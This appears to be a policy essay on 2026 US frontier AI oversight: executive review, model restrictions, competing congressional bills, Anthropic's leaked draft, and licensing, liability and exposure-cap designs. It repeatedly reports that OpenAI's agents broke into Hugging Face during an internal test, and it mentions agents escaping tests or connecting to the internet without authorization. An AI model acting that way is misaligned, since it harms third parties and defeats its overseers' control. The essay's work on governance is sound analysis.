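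In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a framework for the government to vet the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their public release. Developers would take part voluntarily.

That same month the government forced Anthropic to restrict two models it had just unveiled, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A directive barred foreign nationals from using them, and the company took both offline to comply. On June 26 the administration let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again, but only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of the two, stayed offline. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, who said almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the government's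 action.

OpenAI announced on the same day that only customers approved by the administration, about 20 at first, could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said that Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold and that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default".

In July CNBC reported that the government was also choosing who could join Project Glasswing and Daybreak, the programs through which Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected partners early access to their cybersecurity models. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary", but CNBC's two sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

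The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Conner pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or who had been allowed to read it.

Both descriptions are partly right. The executive order makes review voluntary, and no statute requires developers to wait for approval. But a company that had watched Anthropic lose two products within days of launch would have good reason to cooperate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

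Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that officials were deciding "company by company" with no law or process. Separate decisions are a good way to stop a weak developer from relying on a strong one's record, but nobody outside can check whether two companies faced the same test. When the FDA's generic drug reviewers had that much discretion in the 1980s, some took bribes to favor one applicant over another. Nobody has shown anything like that in the AI reviews, but unpublished criteria would make favoritism hard to detect.

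### Which developers the review reaches

The blog post counted the five companies with testing agreements as every major American developer, but Meta was not among them. Three of the five (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had the highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's July ratings. xAI had an F, so the agreements covered at least one weak developer. The institute also rated Meta and four foreign companies, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which had an agreement in May.

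The June restrictions applied to the developers with the most capable models. This makes sense as a first priority, but it could let a careless developer with a weaker model avoid review. Suppose officials review any model within 5% of the best one. If the best model scores 100 on some measure of hacking ability in June, they review everything above 95. By December the best model scores 130 and the cutoff has risen to about 124. A developer can then release a model that scores 110 without review, although it is more dangerous than the one that worried the government in June. Officials could prevent this by setting a fixed cutoff and raising it only when they had evidence that defenses had improved. The framework is secret, so nobody outside knows which kind of cutoff it uses.

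Open-weight models need review before release even more, because their developers can't withdraw them. The government could limit Sol to 20 customers because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them, and an order to stop distribution won't remove the copies, so a review after release is nearly useless.

Licensing rules are hardest to enforce against foreign developers. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026 covers any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a large enough model, which could include Chinese or French companies. But a foreign company with no American staff or property could ignore a fine. The government would have more influence over American cloud companies that offered the foreign company's model, but not over someone who had downloaded it.

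In these cases a weaker developer avoids review because the system does not cover it. The developer does not rely on Anthropic's or OpenAI's good record, so stricter tests for those two companies would not bring it under review.

### The three bills

Senator Adam Schiff of California announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. In the House, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy had released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, then a discussion draft. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

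*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table adds a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
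|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department |
| What a model needs | Approval before release | To meet safety standards that the government sets | No binding federal safety standard | No federal safety standard |
| Who can block a model | The government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary | The government | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to |
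| Stronger state laws on frontier AI | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force | Some are overridden |

MONITOR is the only full licensing system of the three, because a developer would have to wait for approval before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the administration already does. A developer with a poor record would need approval even if regulators had found no emergency, but much would depend on how thoroughly the verification organizations tested the model.

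The three writers consider SAFE the strongest. Its evaluators would test models before release and also before a company used them internally, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. CAISI could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep people meaningfully in charge of AI research. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors also promise civil penalties and describe the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

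SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most developers would not face the new standards until July 2028.

According to the official *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July FRONTIER Act (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026), companies' duties depend on their size. A bill can thus unintentionally treat a strong developer and a weak one differently.

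| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties in the July version |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent over three years | Also hire a licensed organization to judge whether its precautions are good enough |

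An auditor would therefore have checked whether a company that had spent $9 billion kept its own promises, but nobody would have had to judge whether those promises were adequate. The regulator could have set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would have helped. Even so, a careless company in the middle tier would have faced an easier test than a careful company in the top one.

For very large developers, the July bill defined adequate precautions as those that made a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is reasonable in principle, but the company keeps much of the benefit while other people bear much of the risk. The balance would also be very hard to calculate. If a model adds $20 billion to the economy and has some unknown chance of helping to cause an epidemic, two honest evaluators could easily disagree about whether it passes.

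The July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

In September, Senate leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing another bill. It would impose a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. They had not published the bill's text.

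### Anthropic's leaked draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on October 16, 2026. The bill would let the government stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 counts as catastrophic, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

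The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block anything. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and objected that it did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use.

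*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) also criticized the rules for evaluators, under which evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define a safe model. Charlie Bullock, who had supported an earlier House draft on the condition that Congress fix its treatment of state laws, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

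This last criticism is most relevant to weaker developers. A careful company could hire a demanding evaluator and a careless company could hire a lenient one, yet both could tell customers that an independent evaluator had examined their models under federal law. The careless company would benefit from trust that was based on other companies' good evaluations.

Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved, because officials had taken two of its models off the market in June on grounds that outside experts disputed. The draft also had better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research, as Hashim acknowledges. But a court could protect a company from arbitrary orders without the draft's other limits. The July FRONTIER Act let the government act first in an emergency and gave the developer a quick hearing afterward.

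Zvi Mowshowitz thought the draft showed that Anthropic feared rules against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### Licensing the developer, the model or the use

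Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that frontier AI rules should apply to companies rather than to individual models, an approach they call entity-based regulation. A law would cover a developer based on a feature of the company, such as its spending on AI research, instead of the computing power used to train one model. Computing power is a poor guide to danger because a developer can improve a model a great deal after its main training. Many risks also come from how a company works, including how it guards its models' weights and what it lets those models do internally.

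This approach works well when safety depends on how a developer behaves. An inspector who visits a company can learn whether its engineers investigate strange behavior by their agents, which no test of a finished model will reveal. The spending tiers in the July FRONTIER Act are based on a similar idea, although that bill also keeps a computing threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is mainly about which companies a regulator should watch. Passing an inspection doesn't mean a company should be free to release whatever it builds next. OpenAI had some of the best published practices in the industry, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face. A license for the whole company would let it release a new model on the safety record of its older ones. A spending threshold could also miss a weaker developer that builds a dangerous model on a small budget by using efficient methods or copying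 others' work.

Licensing each model separately avoids this problem, because each model needs its own evidence. Regulators must still decide when an updated model becomes a new one. The July FRONTIER Act left the regulator to define a "substantial" modification. A loose definition could let a developer change an approved model a little at a time without a new license, much as successive medical devices in a 510(k) chain can become less and less like the first.

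The government can also license particular uses. In June it allowed Mythos 5 for cyber defenders but not for the public, a sensible way to get some of the benefit while limiting misuse. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) generally favors regulating AI through each industry's existing laws. A hospital regulator, for example, could check a diagnostic tool without judging the model behind it. Regulating by use doesn't help with an agent that breaks out of a test, since nobody applied for permission to use it that way.

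Companies can legitimately share some evidence under any of these systems. If a cloud company offers an exact copy of an approved model, it can rely on the developer's tests of what that model can do, as a generic drug maker relies on trials of the original molecule. But it can't rely on the developer's staff to spot customers who misuse the copy, because those staff don't work for the cloud company. A regulator could accept the developer's test results and ask the cloud company for new evidence that it can detect misuse.

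### Fast tracks and expiry dates

A regulator with many models to test will be tempted to give trusted companies a shorter review. That could free its staff to examine less familiar developers, and companies might behave better to keep the shorter review. But the FDA's Precertification pilot for medical software companies never produced a reliable score for a company's culture, and regulators know even less about what makes an AI developer safe.

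A fast track would also need strict entry rules. If signing the September accord were enough, xAI would qualify on the same terms as Anthropic. A safer version would require recent evidence about the company itself, apply only to small updates and end automatically after a serious incident. The regulator could fully review a random sample of fast-track models. If it sampled one in ten, a company that submitted 20 poor updates would have about an 88% chance of facing at least one full review.

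Licenses should expire too, because an old approval is weak evidence of how a company works now. The July FRONTIER Act put the time limit on restrictions instead. A developer could keep offering a model indefinitely, while the government had to make a new finding every 90 days to keep one off the market. This protects companies from officials who would rather not revisit a bad decision. But a developer whose safety team had resigned would not have to requalify, although its yearly audit might reveal the problem. If licenses expired after a year, the company would have to show that it still had people doing the safety work.

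### Who does the testing

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, warns that an approval requirement works only as well as CAISI can keep up with new models. An overworked agency could approve models after a superficial review or delay safe ones for months. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private testers.

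Lorica doubts that government agencies can hire enough people who understand these systems. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports FRONTIER, likewise thinks private specialists have more expertise and capacity. Lorica also worries about who pays those specialists. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and the rating agencies gave top grades to many shaky mortgage securities. Lorica prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards and has long studied how products fail.

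Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could remove most of that incentive by collecting the fees and assigning evaluators itself. The July FRONTIER Act instead relied on licensing and on a yearly Government Accountability Office report about whether the evaluators were independent of the industry.

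ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government do the testing at first and approve private testers as a market develops. This seems the best option for handling weak developers, because they could not choose a lenient tester in the early years. It would still require money and staff that CAISI may not have.

Many advocacy groups care more about who sets the standard. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked for binding standards set by the government instead of by companies. Schiff (2026) made a similar point that month in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but thought a law should require every company to have them.

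### Liability

Liability gives each developer a reason to be careful, since a company that pays for the damage its models do gains nothing from a competitor's good record. It also doesn't require a regulator to predict every danger in advance. SAFE would apply liability to unintended actions by models, which could cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

The threat of liability is weaker for the worst harms. A developer worth $5 billion would bear at most 5% of the cost of a $100 billion disaster. Mandatory insurance could help, but as Lorica points out, insurers have little data for pricing such risks. An insurer that charged every new developer the industry's average premium would also undercharge careless ones at first.

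Congress could undermine liability by protecting licensed companies from lawsuits. A developer that barely passed the test would then get the same protection as the best one, including for failures the test did not cover. The Institute for Security and Technology favors liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor", but notes that OpenAI's proposal stated this principle without settling the details.

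### A minimum set by the best 12%

The Clean Air Act uses the best performers' records to set a stricter standard for everyone else. Since 1990 it has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit toxic air pollution from each category of large industrial source. If a category has at least 30 existing sources, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of sources the agency has data on. In smaller categories, it must be at least as strict as the average of the best five.

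Suppose 50 plants make the same chemical. The typical plant emits 10 grams of a pollutant per ton of product, and the best six average 2 grams. The limit for existing plants must be about 2 grams or lower, even if the typical plant would find that hard to meet, though the agency makes some allowance for normal variation. Existing plants generally get up to three years to comply. A newly built plant has to match the best-controlled similar source from the start.

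Here, a dirty plant has to install better controls because they have worked at a clean plant in the same industry. It gets no benefit from sharing an industry with the clean plant, which is nearly the opposite of what happened with Responsible Care.

Frontier AI has fewer than 30 developers, so the rule for small categories would apply. The five best scores in the Future of Life Institute's July ratings average 1.83, a little below a C. A new developer would have to match Anthropic's 2.66. But these grades are experts' opinions, and a law would need something inspectors could measure, such as the share of simulated attacks a model's safeguards stop or how quickly staff notice an agent's unauthorized internet connection.

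A measurable minimum might work well for practices like these, but for dangers that no developer yet knows how to control, it would have the same weakness as Europe's state-of-the-art standard. The EPA also reviews its limits only about every eight years, which would be far too slow for AI.

### An exposure cap

A regulator could also let a company grow only as fast as its own record justifies. Suppose that the regulator wants to be reasonably confident that a robotaxi company's next stage of driving will cause no more than five serious crashes on average. By the rule of three, a company with n crash-free miles has a 95% upper bound of 3/n on its crash rate. If it drives m more miles, the upper bound on the expected number of crashes is

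m × 3/n

Setting this to 5 gives m = 5n/3. A company with 3 million clean miles could drive 5 million more, and one with 15 million clean miles could drive 25 million more. A company might still have more than five crashes through bad luck, because the cap applies to the average.

The cap changes with new evidence. If the first company completes its 5 million miles without a crash, it has 8 million clean miles and can drive about 13 million more. If it has one crash, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and it can drive only about 8.4 million more. A newcomer with no miles would get an allowance of zero, so it would need a small starting allowance or a supervised trial.

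The same method shows the effect of pooling the records of the two hypothetical developers in the earlier robotaxi example. The leader had 18 serious crashes in 90 million miles, and the laggard had 20 in 10 million.

| Record used | Upper bound on crashes per million miles | Further miles allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's own | 0.30 | About 17 million |
| Laggard's own | 2.9 | About 1.7 million |
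| Both together | 0.50 | About 10 million |

If the regulator applied the combined record to each company, the laggard could drive about six times as far as its own record justified. At its past crash rate, it would have about 20 serious crashes in the next stage instead of three or four. The leader would have to drive less than its own record justified.

This rule fits frontier AI badly, mainly because each model is new. A robotaxi company may reasonably keep most of its record after a small software change. But a developer that replaces one model with a much more capable one can't assume the new model will behave like the old one, so its count of clean uses should return to zero, or close to it. By the time the developer has built up another record, it may be ready to release the next model.

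The worst harms are also too rare and too severe for a limit of five. For an attack that could kill thousands of people, a regulator might want the upper bound on the expected number of attacks to be 0.01. Then m = n/300, so a model with 300 million harmless uses could have only 1 million more, which is too few for any company to run a business. A clean record would not be very reassuring either, since someone planning an attack might wait for a better model or need months to find a way around the safeguards. Crash rates don't have this problem because pedestrians aren't trying to cause crashes.

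A cap could still help with more common, less serious failures, such as agents gaining unauthorized access to outside computers. A developer might run 1,000 agents under close supervision, count their attempts to break the rules, and expand only if the rate stayed low. Companies would have to tell regulators how many hours the agents had worked. OpenAI's release of Sol to about 20 customers was also a kind of cap, although the government did not say what evidence would be needed to lift it.

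### Does licensing keep newcomers out?

Licensing costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. Suppose tests, audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year. That is about 3% of the budget of a developer that spends $300 million a year on AI, but 0.1% for one that spends $10 billion. Delays also do more harm to a new company with only one product and limited cash. Large companies can afford lobbyists and lawyers, and they may persuade regulators to require whatever they already do. OpenAI's early support for licensing made this seem plausible.

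NetChoice raised a related objection to a House draft, warning that audits and data sharing could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Evaluators need access to confidential material, and one who later worked for a competitor could reveal it to them. Congress could reduce this risk by penalizing disclosure and limiting where evaluators may work next.

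Supporters of FRONTIER answer that its heaviest duties would apply to very few companies. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the July version, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A startup that fine-tunes someone else's model would normally fall far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An earlier House draft went further and exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

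This answers most of the objection, but like SB 53's revenue threshold, an exemption for small companies also exempts careless ones. It would be better to base the main safety tests on what a model can do and vary the paperwork by company size. The government could also run the tests at its own expense, so that a newcomer would pay little unless its model needed better safeguards.

Separate tests can help a new company. Without them, customers and officials tend to trust familiar names, and a careful newcomer has no easy way to show that it is careful. Cruise got California's first permit for paid driverless rides more than a year before Waymo got one, so the state's robotaxi permits did not always go to the strongest company first. Fast tracks based on reputation are harder to defend, because a newcomer has no reputation and an established company can keep a good one for some time after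 its standards slip.

Incumbents can also gain when a law sets stricter requirements for new companies than for existing ones, as the Clean Air Act does for new plants. The usual justification is that building good controls into a new plant costs less than adding them to an old one. A new AI developer can likewise design secure systems from the start, but an established developer can do the same when it trains its next model. A fair rule would therefore apply the same standard to every new model, whoever made it.
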